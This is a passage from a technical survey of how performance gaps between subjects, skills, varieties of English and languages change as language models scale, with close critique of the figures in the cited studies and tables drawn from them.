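The ratio grows on all three tests, though only slightly on IFEval, while the difference shrinks on HumanEval. A floor shared by both mixtures can't explain the growth, because it would push the ratio towards 1. However, these gaps are between two mixtures on the same test, not between two tests of the same model.

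The same experiment gives limited evidence of the second kind of gap. With equal amounts of data from every domain, the larger model's loss was 32% lower than the smaller one's on HumanEval but only 10% lower on GSM8K. With the mixture predicted to be best for GSM8K, the larger model's loss on GSM8K was 21% lower. The mixture therefore affected both the smaller model's loss and how much the loss fell with scale. Two model sizes are too few to tell whether the mixture changed the exponent or caused a temporary shift between the terms of the subgroup law.

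## Academic subjects and skills

MMLU covers 57 subjects in one question format, which makes it possible to compare fields of knowledge. Held and colleagues sorted the subjects into STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), the humanities (including law and philosophy), the social sciences, and a miscellaneous group that includes health and business. They used STEM as the baseline and measured each gap on all three collections of training text, which shows whether the choice of text changes how fast a gap closes.

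### The gaps to STEM

The table gives the gaps as Held and colleagues report them. A negative figure means a higher loss than on STEM.

| Training text | Compute (FLOPs) | Humanities | Social sciences | Miscellaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | 10^18 | −29% | −16% | −19% |
| CommonPile | 10^20 | within 5% | within 5% | within 5% |
| DCLM Baseline | 10^18 | −21% | −8% | −4% |
| DCLM Baseline | 10^20 | −12% | −2% | parity |
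| Nemotron-CC | 10^18 | −21% | −9% | −8% |
| Nemotron-CC | 10^20 | −4% | parity | parity |

All nine gaps narrow, but at very different rates. The humanities gap shrinks by about four fifths on Nemotron-CC and by less than half on DCLM, although both datasets consist largely of web pages.

Held and colleagues attribute the differences to what the collections contain. CommonPile has academic work from many disciplines and public legal documents, while web pages have little sound legal or philosophical material. This explanation fits the slow progress on DCLM but not the starting points, since the small models trained on CommonPile have the widest humanities gap. One possible reason is that the academic papers in CommonPile help with STEM even more than the legal documents help with law.

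The reported percentages appear to divide the baseline by the comparison, although the paper's formula divides the comparison by the baseline. On Nemotron-CC, the STEM loss falls from 2.45 to 1.56 and the humanities loss from 3.16 to 1.61, though 1.61 is a value on the fitted line, not a measured loss. By the paper's formula, the first gap is 3.16 / 2.45 = 1.29, so the humanities loss is 29% higher. The reported −21% is much closer to the inverse, 2.45 / 3.16 = 0.775, or −22.5%. Even with the division reversed, the percentages agree only roughly with the losses.

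If the percentages are inverse ratios, the −29% for CommonPile means that the humanities loss is 41% higher than the STEM loss. The convention also affects the extrapolated compute at which the two losses become equal on DCLM. If the DCLM figures are inverse ratios, Δβ for the humanities is about −0.023 and the losses become equal near 2 × 10^22 FLOPs. If they mean that the humanities loss is 21% and then 12% higher, Δβ is about −0.017 and the losses become equal near 9 × 10^22 FLOPs.

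### Parity or reversal

The Nemotron-CC losses avoid this ambiguity. Over two tenfold increases in compute, the exponents are

β_STEM = log₁₀(2.45 / 1.56) / 2 = 0.098

β_humanities = log₁₀(3.16 / 1.61) / 2 = 0.146

so Δβ is about −0.048, roughly twice the DCLM value. The ratio falls from 1.29 to 1.03, and the crossing formula puts equality at 1.9 × 10^20 FLOPs, less than double the largest budget in the suite.

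Held and colleagues conclude that all the subject groups converge towards similar performance, but their formula implies that the humanities loss would fall below the STEM loss. On the fitted lines, it would be 8% lower at 10^21 FLOPs and about a third lower at the compute used for Chinchilla. The crossing point is fairly secure if the lines stay straight, because they are already so close. If the humanities loss at 10^20 FLOPs had been 2% higher or lower, the crossing would move only to 3.2 or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs, respectively.

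Whether the lines stay straight is much less certain. The next table shows the ratio of humanities loss to STEM loss under three assumptions about the irreducible loss. Each curve passes through the four Nemotron-CC losses, but the irreducible losses are invented.

| Assumed floor | 10^18 | 10^19 | 10^20 | 10^21 | 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.29 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 1.0 for both | 1.29 | 1.13 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
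| 0.5 for STEM, 1.0 for the humanities | 1.29 | 1.11 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.09 |

In the first curve, the gap reverses. In the second, the ratio dips slightly below 1 and eventually returns to it, which is the closest of the three to lasting parity. In the third, the gap stops closing and then reopens. Within the measured range, the three ratios never differ by more than 4%, a small difference given that compute explains only 61% of the variation in loss on this test. The experiment therefore supports a narrowing gap, but not parity or reversal. Training a few models with 10^21 FLOPs could show whether the first or third curve fits better.

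The question format is another reason to be careful about extrapolating. The prompt lists four options, and the evaluator scores the letter together with the text of the answer. A model that has learned to copy a listed option but still guesses which one is right has a loss of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, in every subject. Held and colleagues label the MMLU curves both as loss and as bits per byte, so the unit is unclear. If it is nats per answer, then 1.56 and 1.61 are close to the guessing level, and some of the convergence may come from better copying instead of better knowledge of law and philosophy. Once models reached the guessing level, their loss would fall further only as they learned to choose correctly, possibly at different rates in different subjects.

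DeepMind's 2021 report on Gopher gives the reversal some support. It compared the 280-billion-parameter model with smaller ones trained on the same amount of text. The gains from size were large in medicine, science, the social sciences and the humanities, but small in mathematics and logical reasoning. This roughly fits the humanities continuing to improve faster than at least the mathematical part of STEM. But the report measured accuracy, which can hide progress near the guessing level, and it varied only the number of parameters.

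### Hundreds of kinds of text

The appendices to Paloma, the benchmark of 546 domains, contain a much finer division than the four subject groups. For each domain, Magnusson and colleagues took the natural logarithm of the loss at two points and divided the fall by the number of tenfold increases between them. The result is about 2.3 times the scaling exponent β, so the difference between two domains is in effect a relative exponent. They measured it two years before Held and colleagues named it.

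The first comparison was between checkpoints at about 20 billion and 150 billion training tokens, for six models with a billion parameters each. At the median, the most improved domain gained 1.57 times as much as the least improved. Leaving out the two models trained on C4 and mC4-en, both filtered from Common Crawl, raised this ratio to 1.94. Those two models got worse on 65 and 43 domains respectively, while the other four got worse in only six cases combined.

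Varying model size gave a similar spread. Among the Pythia models, a public series trained on the same data, loss fell on every domain as model size rose from 160 million parameters to 1 billion, and again from 1 billion to 7 billion. The most improved domain gained about twice as much as the least improved. If the least improved domain had an exponent of 0.04, the most improved would have about 0.08, a difference almost as large as the one between the humanities and STEM on Nemotron-CC.

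These figures probably overstate the typical difference because they compare extremes picked from hundreds of slopes. Each slope is based on two points, so noise alone would spread them out. Slow improvement also has several causes. For one discussion forum about dating and sexuality, Magnusson and colleagues suspect that mC4-en's content filter had removed the relevant vocabulary from the training text. Within Wikipedia, the difference between earth sciences and visual arts may reflect how much text on each the training data contained, or how varied that text was. The model may have had little left to gain on a collection of generated mathematics problems, which improved least in its group but had lower perplexity than the most improved domain.

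Magnusson and colleagues also compared models on individual vocabulary items, the strings a tokenizer can produce. Pythia-7B has a lower perplexity than Pythia-1B on every domain, but the smaller model predicts some items better. The average share of such items ranges from 8.5% in a collection of popular websites to 32.1% in a collection of tweets in African-American and White-aligned English. Most are rare, so they hardly affect the perplexity. But even among frequent items, the smaller model is better on around 10%, including the pronoun "I" in a corpus of regional English, where it occurs 14,703 times.

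On some items, the larger model's loss rose during training while the smaller model's fell. On others, the smaller model was ahead from the start. Since the comparison involves only one model of each size, some of the differences may be accidents of a particular training run, and different items might get worse with another pair of models. Sampling noise is a less likely explanation for the frequent items. They show that a gap between two domains can involve both vocabulary that improves with scale and vocabulary that doesn't.

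### Knowledge and reasoning

Subjects differ in the skills they require as well as in vocabulary. A history question may depend on remembering a date, while a programming problem depends more on applying rules. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) examines whether knowledge and reasoning need the same balance of parameters and training text. It uses code to represent reasoning because reasoning in general is hard to define.

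Researchers ran IsoFLOP sweeps at nine budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, with models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters. At each budget, they found the model size with the lowest loss on each of 19 test sets and compared it with the optimum for general text that Llama 3's developers had published. To avoid choosing a pattern after the fact, they formed their hypotheses on half of the test material and checked them on the other half. They found that knowledge questions favoured larger models trained on less text, while code favoured smaller models trained on more.

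The training mixture could have caused this, since about 58% of it was rich in factual knowledge and only 20% was code. Roberts and colleagues therefore varied the share of knowledge from 22% to 85% and the share of code from about 11% to more than 80%, training 16 models on each mixture. As a skill's share rose, its loss fell and the best model size for it grew. Adding code lowered the loss on code by more than moving to the next compute budget did. But when knowledge and code had equal shares, knowledge still needed more parameters. The best model sizes for the two skills matched only when the mixture held about 2.1 times as much code as knowledge.

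Roberts and colleagues suggest that facts are harder to compress than code. A programming rule covers many cases, whereas knowing one author's birthplace is little help in predicting another's, so a model needs capacity to store each fact. This explanation is consistent with the evidence on rare facts in the previous section, but it remains a hypothesis, and the experiments with different mixtures cover only the smallest budget.

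These results conflict with Brandfonbrener and colleagues' law, which gives the same best model size for every distribution. They also mean that the gap between skills can change at fixed compute, because over-training a small model should hurt performance on knowledge tasks more than on programming. A relative scaling curve for "compute-optimal" models therefore depends on the text used to define the optimum. Two collections of web pages behaved like tests of knowledge, and a collection of code behaved like tests of code. At the smallest budget, the choice of validation text changed the estimated best size by over 30% for the standard mixture and by almost 50% for some others.

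The difference still exceeded 10% at the three largest compute budgets, but it was smaller than at the low end of the range. The loss curve is also flatter at high compute, so missing the optimum raises the loss even less there. Roberts and colleagues show that the best model for knowledge differs from the best model for code at a given budget. They did not estimate whether the gap between the two losses closes as compute grows.

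### One general factor

Outside such experiments, model size, training data and post-training all change together. Comparisons of published models still show how strongly different skills correlate, usually through principal component analysis. This method takes a table of models and their benchmark scores and finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on.

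*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applies principal component analysis to the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on exam questions, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability. The first component, which is close to an average of all the scores, accounts for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three account for about 97%. The second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mostly programming. Two earlier analyses cited in the paper agree fairly well. One found that a single factor explained 85% of the variation on two leaderboards, and the other found that three factors explained 82% on a third leaderboard.

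It is tempting to infer that all skills improve together and the gaps between them stay put. That doesn't follow. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points on one test and 2 on another. The two scores are perfectly correlated and one factor explains all the variation, yet the gap changes by 8 points each time. In the notation of Ruan and colleagues, reduced to one factor, the error B on benchmark i and the general capability S are

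B_i ≈ γ_i S and S ≈ θ_f log C + ν_f

where γ_i is the weight of the benchmark, and θ_f and ν_f describe how efficiently model family f turns compute C into capability. The slope of each benchmark against log C is then γ_i θ_f. A single factor fixes the ratio between two benchmarks' slopes in every family, but it does not make them equal. The same was true of the fixed relations between losses, which allowed a gap to close or to grow.

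Within model families, where the training recipe stays roughly constant, the first component rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9. The second and third components are also generally linear in log compute, so more compute can change the balance between skills as well as the overall level.

More recent models appear less uniform. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines 39 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component of the underlying scores accounts for only about half of the variation. The second component, which is barely distinguishable from noise, separates models that are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. The five models that score highest on this component are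 all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

The drop from 80% to a half does not show that skills have become less correlated, because Epoch AI used different and mostly harder tests, included models with post-training, and filled in missing scores from similar models. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and the medians within and across categories such as mathematics and coding differed by only 0.11. Part of this agreement is due to the wide range of models, since nearly any test will rank models in the same order when they run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. The tests may disagree about models released within a year of each other. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) also argue in *AI Cartography* that aggregate leaderboard scores contain substantial measurement noise, which makes it unclear when a ranking reflects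 a real difference in capability.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on every task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. The second component slightly supports the contingent view, since it matches Anthropic's evident focus on agentic coding. So does the heavy spending on specialised training data. The distinction matters for forecasting gaps because neglected skills would keep improving with scale in a deep world but fall behind in a contingent one.

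### Time horizons by domain

Benchmark scores have a ceiling, and a percentage point on one test isn't equivalent to a percentage point on another. METR, a research non-profit, avoids part of this problem by measuring skill in human time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human professional needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's software and research tasks, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024.

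METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon measurement to nine existing benchmarks. Horizons for scientific questions, contest mathematics and programming were roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, and doubled every two to six months. Those lengths date from mid-2025 and are now well out of date, so the growth rates matter more. On tests of using a web browser or computer desktop, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's driver-assistance software grew far more slowly, taking about 20 months to double.

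The doubling times of two horizons determine how the ratio between them changes. If both double every four months, the ratio stays constant, and a horizon that is 50 times shorter lags by about 5.6 doublings, or a little under two years. If one doubles every four months and the other every 20, the ratio grows about fivefold each year. By this measure, the gap between programming and computer use was holding steady, while the gap between programming and driving was widening fast. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

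The suites are hard to compare because their measurements differ. The human times come from timed attempts for some benchmarks and from estimates or the length of demonstrations for others. When METR had only an overall score, it assumed that success falls off with task length as steeply as it does on METR's own tasks. Success falls off more steeply on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, so the assumption made progress there look too fast. The driving figures come from a different method. On video questions, longer clips were hardly more difficult, so METR dropped the measure for them. Differences between two and six months are therefore weak evidence that growth rates differ. The contrast with driving is much larger, but it also compares the least similar measurements.

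*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2026, describes two internal estimates of how quickly models' time horizons on cyber security tasks double. AISI uses an 80% success threshold, which gives shorter horizons than METR's 50%. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, and leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

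For software, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results, again at 80% reliability and without Mythos Preview. At these rates, software horizons would grow about sevenfold a year and cyber horizons about sixfold, so the ratio between them would rise by nearly a quarter each year. However, the uncertainty in the cyber figure is large enough to erase that difference. Estimates of the cyber doubling time also differ from each other by more than the software and cyber figures do. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety firm that applied METR's method with ten security professionals, found doubling times of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

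AISI's test suite can hardly measure the newest models because it has only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of which takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth too once AISI lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps models comparable but understates what they can do, and the newest models gain most from having more tokens. A domain with longer test tasks can therefore appear to advance faster simply because its test can still register improvement.

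All these trends plot ability against release dates, so they are weak evidence about the effect of scale itself. Later models tend to have more pretraining compute, but they also have better data, more post-training, more computation for each answer and better software around them. METR notes that benchmark tasks are usually cheap to run and score, so models can easily be improved on them through reinforcement learning. It also suspects that researchers build benchmarks in fields where progress is about to happen. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, most of which no benchmark suite covers.

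Contest mathematics shows how much these other changes can alter a gap. In 2021, larger models in the Gopher family did little better at mathematics than smaller ones. By 2025, a mock version of the AIME, an American school competition, had a doubling time of about three months, among the shortest METR measured. AISI saw a smaller change of the same kind within a single model, Mythos Preview. The first version it tested could not finish "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on a company network, but a later checkpoint finished it in three of ten attempts.

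## Varieties of English

In 2021, DeepMind measured the perplexity of Gopher and smaller models in the same family on two sets of tweets, one aligned with African American demographics and the other with white demographics. The models ranged from 44 million to 280 billion parameters. Perplexity was higher on the African American-aligned tweets at every model size. It fell by roughly the same percentage on both sets as the models grew, so DeepMind concluded that scale did not close the gap.

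That conclusion depends on the measure. When the ratio of two perplexities stays constant, so does the difference between the losses, which means the ratio of the losses grows as both fall. Such a gap widens on the scale that Held and colleagues use.

The tweets also limit what the result can show about dialect. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, inferred the alignment from where people tweeted and the census demographics of those places. They note that not all African Americans speak African American English and that some of its speakers are not African American. The two sets may also differ in topic, which would affect perplexity even if the dialects were equally easy to predict.

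### The International Corpus of English

Held and colleagues used a more carefully matched source, the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words for each national variety, in 500 texts of around 2,000 words. Its compilers sampled the same range of spoken and written genres in each country, from speakers with at least a high-school education. Held and colleagues used only the written texts because the spoken part of the U.S. corpus is unavailable. They measured bits per byte on each variety, with U.S. English as the baseline.

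Loss fell on every variety of English as compute grew, but some gaps with U.S. English widened while others narrowed. The ranges below cover the three collections of training text.

| Variety | Change per tenfold increase in compute (percentage points) | Gap to U.S. English |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | +0.3 to +0.5 | Narrows |
| Singapore | 0 to +0.1 | Roughly constant |
| Nigeria | −0.3 to −0.8 | Widens |
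| Sri Lanka | −0.5 to −0.9 | Widens |

These changes are slow. Even the steepest relative exponent is less than a tenth the size of the one for the humanities on Nemotron-CC. The gap for Sri Lanka grows by less than two points over the whole range of the suite, and would grow by another three to five and a half points if the same slope held for six more tenfold increases.

It is unclear whether the gaps for Nigeria and Sri Lanka also widen in absolute terms. With a baseline exponent of 0.05 and a gap of 5%, the difference in bits per byte shrinks as long as the relative gap grows by less than about 0.55 percentage points per tenfold increase. For both countries, the slope can be above or below that limit, depending on the training text.

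Some varieties change places as training compute increases. Among models trained on DCLM, the lines for Canada and Sri Lanka cross at 3 × 10^19 FLOPs. Judging by the slopes, Canadian English started one or two points behind Sri Lankan English and then overtook it. It would be odd if Canadian English were further from the training data than Sri Lankan English, so the starting gaps probably reflect more than dialect. The Canadian texts may simply be harder to predict. Held and colleagues conclude from such crossings that the variety with the worst results today may not be the one that most needs attention later.

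Their other example is inconsistent. With CommonPile as the training text, they report that Singapore starts below Nigeria and overtakes it at 6 × 10^19 FLOPs, and that at 10^20 FLOPs Singapore is about 2% behind U.S. English and Nigeria about 5%. But the two slopes differ by at most 0.9 points per tenfold increase, so lines that met at 6 × 10^19 would be only 0.2 points apart at 10^20. For the gap to be three points, Singapore would have to have been ahead from the start. The slopes support a growing gap between the two countries, but if the other figures are right, the reported crossing is wrong.

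### Online population as an explanation

To investigate why performance improves faster on some varieties, Held and colleagues plotted each country's slope against the estimated number of English speakers who were online there when the corpus was collected. The comparison includes the four countries in the table, plus Hong Kong, India, Ireland, Jamaica, the Philippines, and Trinidad and Tobago. The correlation was 0.82 for two of the training collections and 0.84 for the third. Each tenfold increase in speakers was associated with a slope 0.3 to 0.4 points higher. With each tenfold increase in compute, performance would therefore improve by about 0.6 to 0.8 points more for a country with 10 million online speakers than for one with 100,000.

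With only ten countries, a correlation of 0.82 would have a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 0.4 to 0.96, if they were a random sample. The agreement between the three collections is weaker evidence than it might seem, because all three use the same test texts and population estimates. The published p-values of 0.002 and 0.001 also fit eleven data points better than ten, so the plot may include the United States, which has a slope of zero by definition and a very large online population.

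Held and colleagues also used population as a stand-in for training share, which they did not measure. The number of people online in a country decades ago may be a poor guide to how much of its English remains in a recent web crawl after filtering. That number may also correlate with other relevant factors, such as how closely a country's written English resembles American usage. Counting the text from each country in the three training collections would be a more direct test, but it would be difficult because web pages rarely identify the writer's variety of English.

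Held and colleagues interpret the correlation as support for the work of Rolf and colleagues, but it matches that work only loosely. In the subgroup law, a small share raises a group's loss directly and affects the slope only through the balance between the two data terms, so one would first expect population to correlate with the starting levels. In the corpus results, population correlates with the slopes but shows no clear relation to the starting levels, although differences in how predictable the texts are could hide one.

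### More parameters or more text

Compute-optimal scaling increases both parameters and training text, so its results cannot show which of the two changes the gaps. DeepMind had varied only the number of parameters. Held and colleagues varied each separately, first increasing model size with the amount of text fixed, then increasing the amount of text with the model fixed at 40 million parameters. Larger models changed the gaps in much the same way as compute-optimal scaling did. More text improved performance on every variety and left the lines almost perfectly parallel. The researchers conclude that model size causes the changes in relative performance.

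The paper is inconsistent about the fixed amount of training text in the first sweep. The main text gives 10 billion tokens, while the figure caption gives about 500 million. For the plotted sizes of about 100 million to 1 billion parameters, 10 billion tokens means 100 to 10 tokens per parameter, a range that includes the compute-optimal ratio of about 20. With 500 million tokens, the ratio would be 5 to 0.5, and all the models would be badly short of data. The larger figure seems more likely if the sweep reuses models from the suite, because training a 100-million-parameter model on 500 million tokens would take only 3 × 10^17 FLOPs, less than the suite's smallest budget.

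The second sweep has the opposite imbalance. Its 40-million-parameter model saw roughly 10 to 100 billion tokens, or 250 to 2,500 per parameter. One might suspect that such a small model had simply stopped learning, in which case parallel lines would mean little. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues suggests otherwise:

| Sweep | Loss at the start | Loss at the end | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million parameters, 10 to 100 billion tokens | 3.40 | 3.09 | 9% |
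| 10 billion tokens, 100 million to 1 billion parameters | 3.12 | 2.69 | 13% |

The formula comes from other training data, so these losses are rough estimates, but they suggest that the small model still had a fair amount to gain from more text. If the gaps depended only on the overall loss, they should have moved during the second sweep too, by perhaps two thirds as much as during the first. The parallel lines are therefore evidence against the idea that one loss fully determines another, though a shift of half a point would be easy to miss on a plot.

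The sweep can't show how a larger model would respond to more text. A model with 40 million parameters may have room only for the vocabulary and grammar that all varieties share. Extra text would then improve its predictions for every variety by similar proportions, but the model still wouldn't learn words specific to Nigeria or Sri Lanka. This would fit the finding of Huang and colleagues that updates from common text overwrite rare skills in small networks. A model with a billion parameters could retain more of those words, so additional text might change the gaps. The claim that data leaves relative performance unchanged is therefore supported at only one model size, far below the sizes that developers deploy. Repeating the sweep with a larger model would test the claim.

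### Judging speakers by their dialect

Better prediction of a dialect does not guarantee better treatment of its speakers. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that developers should look beyond accuracy and perplexity to how systems affect people's lives. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) studied one such effect in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, which *Nature* published later that year as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*.

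Their method adapts an old experiment in which listeners hear speakers in different dialects and rate their character. The researchers gave a model a text in African American English, such as a tweet beginning "I be so happy", and measured the probability it assigned to various adjectives as descriptions of the writer. They repeated this with a Standard American English text, which had the same meaning in the stricter version of the test. The prompts never mentioned race, so a difference in the adjectives is evidence of covert prejudice. To measure overt prejudice, the researchers asked about African Americans explicitly.

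Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models. The table gives the adjectives that four of them associated most strongly with African Americans in the two tests.

| Model | Overt test | Covert test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| T5 | radical, passionate, musical, artistic, ambitious | dirty, ignorant, rude, stupid, lazy |
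| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

The overt associations became entirely positive in the later models, while the covert ones remained negative. The covert associations were more negative than any stereotypes psychologists had recorded among Americans since 1933. The prejudice also affected hypothetical decisions. Models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, and more often chose to convict them or sentence them to death. Further tests indicated that a general bias against nonstandard text doesn't adequately explain the results.

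Hofmann and colleagues conclude that neither increasing model size nor training with human feedback mitigates covert prejudice. Human feedback also widens the gap between covert and overt stereotypes, because models learn to avoid the overt ones. The table alone cannot separate the effects of size, training data and human feedback, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ from GPT-2 in all three. But it does show why a test that names the group can give a misleading picture of progress.

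*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports a related result for newer models. When the prompt named the dialect and GPT-4o mini rated each tweet separately, most differences in its confidence between the two dialects were close to zero. Small differences remained at the higher scores, especially for negative traits. This result is about how the question is asked and does not test the effect of model size.

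### Loss and reasoning in two dialects

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compared loss on 1,200 reasoning problems, each written in both Standard American and African American English. Matching the problems removes the differences in topic that complicate the Gopher result. Nine base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, all had a higher loss on the African American English versions. The gap ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 nats per token, with a mean of 0.56, and Yang found that it did not depend on model family or size. A gap of 0.56 nats means that the typical correct token receives about 43% less probability in the African American English version.

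As in DeepMind's experiment, a constant difference would mean a growing ratio. But this evidence is weaker than a scaling curve because Yang trained no models, and the three model families differ in their training data and tokenizers.

Yang also tested instruction-tuned models, including larger ones, on the problems. The next table shows their accuracy when they reasoned step by step. The last column gives the error rate on African American English divided by the error rate on Standard American English.

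| Model | Standard American English | African American English | Gap (points) | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | 63.9% | 59.7% | 4.2 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 27B | 66.7% | 65.1% | 1.6 | 1.05 |
| Llama 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 | 1.13 |
| Llama 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 | 1.17 |
| Qwen 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | 1.5 | 1.08 |
| Qwen 27B | 92.3% | 87.9% | 4.4 | 1.57 |
| GPT-5.5 Mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | 3.4 | 1.34 |
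| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 | 1.35 |

In three families, the gap in points is smaller for the larger model. In Qwen it is larger, partly because the 8-billion-parameter model did almost 6 points better in African American English on planning problems, which looks like noise. The ratio of error rates is less encouraging. The three models with accuracies above 90% on Standard American English make 34% to 57% more errors in African American English, while the others make 5% to 17% more. Two sizes per family are too few to establish a trend, but the absolute gaps alone would make the strongest models look more consistent across dialects than they are.

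Most of Yang's other experiments concern the source of the gap. Feeding text to the models one character at a time, which bypasses the usual tokenization, widened the accuracy gap in five of nine models and narrowed it in four. Yang also compared the weight updates that different texts would cause in training. The updates were less similar for two versions of the same problem in different dialects (a cosine similarity of 0.35) than for two unrelated problems in Standard American English (0.57). This suggests that what a model learns from one dialect may transfer imperfectly to the other, but it does not show how that transfer changes with scale.

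### Recognising a variety

In *DialectLLM*, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell varieties of English apart. They wrote conversations with the help of language models, then converted them into nine national varieties using rules that native linguists had checked. Seventeen models had to name the variety of a conversation and, in a separate task, choose the reply that suited it.

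Accuracy on both tasks rose with model size and then levelled off at around 70%. The sizes of the three Claude models are guesses, including 2 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.1, so the size at which accuracy levelled off is uncertain. The tested models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Small models tended to answer "American" or "British" regardless of the text. This made them look better on short conversations, which often contain too few clues to rule out either answer. On conversations with the strongest grammatical features, every model below 8 billion parameters did worse than a rule that always answers "British". A study limited to short texts would therefore underestimate how much model size matters.

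Even the largest models had difficulty identifying Canadian English. Claude Opus 4.1 identified it correctly 33% of the time and called it American 31% of the time. Qwen3-235B identified it correctly 15% of the time and called it American 69%. Yet Canada is the country whose gap in loss narrows with scale. Both results are possible because a variety close to American English can be easy to predict but hard to recognise. A shrinking loss gap is therefore weak evidence about whether a model will adapt its replies to Canadian users.

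The native linguists also judged that earlier rule-based conversions often produced exaggerated or outdated dialect, which affects the measurement of loss. Part of Yang's study uses such text, and there the perplexity of Singaporean English was nearly five times that of the matching American text. In the International Corpus of English, the 2% gap for Singapore corresponds to a perplexity ratio of only about 1.05, assuming 0.9 bits per byte and four bytes per token. Educated writing understates how far everyday usage departs from American English, and automatic conversion can overstate it. A researcher therefore has to decide which speakers' Singaporean English to measure before asking how the gap changes with scale.

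Oh and colleagues found that targeted training can improve accuracy more than using a larger model. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on their conversations raised its accuracy on single-turn conversations from about 30% to about 90%, above that of the much larger models, though the test conversations came from the same process as the training examples. On selected natural texts from six countries in the International Corpus of English, accuracy rose from 38.9% to 58.3%, a smaller gain but harder to attribute to quirks of the artificial data.

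## Other languages and regions of the world

Varieties of English share most of their vocabulary and grammar, so most of what a model learns from American English also applies to Nigerian English. Hindi and Japanese overlap with English far less, and a multilingual model has to fit the words and rules of every language into one set of weights. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality in each language the curse of multilinguality. A larger model has more weights for the languages to share, which should help those with little training text. Whether their gap to English narrows as models grow depends on the task and on how one measures the gap, and the choice of measure matters even more here than it does for dialects.

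### Sharing one model among many languages

He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, trained more than 100 models on 23 languages from five language families. They varied the sampling ratio, the share of the training text from each family. Their results supported the hypothesis that the loss on a family depends on its own ratio and not on how the other families divide the rest. The best ratios for models with 85 million parameters also worked well at 1.2 billion. If extra capacity made a small share much less harmful, the best ratios should have shifted. So share seems mainly to set the level of a family's loss, as in the subgroup law of Rolf and colleagues, though this comparison covers only a 14-fold range of model sizes.

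Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) covered a wider range in *ATLAS*, with 774 training runs, models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters and more than 400 training languages. By their fitted law, a developer who doubles the number of languages needs about 1.18 times the parameters and 1.66 times the total text to keep the loss in each language the same, which roughly doubles the compute. Each language then has 17% less text of its own, and transfer from the other languages compensates for this.

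Sharing a model's capacity among languages adds less to its loss, in absolute terms, as the model grows. By the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the penalty for limited size is 0.77 nats at 100 million parameters and 0.16 at 10 billion. If additional languages raise this penalty by 10% (an invented figure), they add 0.077 nats to the small model's loss and 0.016 to the large one's. But the penalty applies to English too, so the gap between English and another language narrows only if the other language's penalty is larger to begin with or falls faster.

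### The same errands in eleven languages

Most evidence on finished models comes from translated tests. In *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) translated a benchmark for agents, which are models that plan and use software tools to carry out a task. The agent works in a simulated phone with email, a calendar and other apps, and passes only if its actions and final answer match a reference. The researchers ran four sizes of Qwen 3.5, Alibaba's open-weight model family, on 640 scenarios in English and in each of ten other languages. Three of the four are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The three ratios in the table come from the published success rates.

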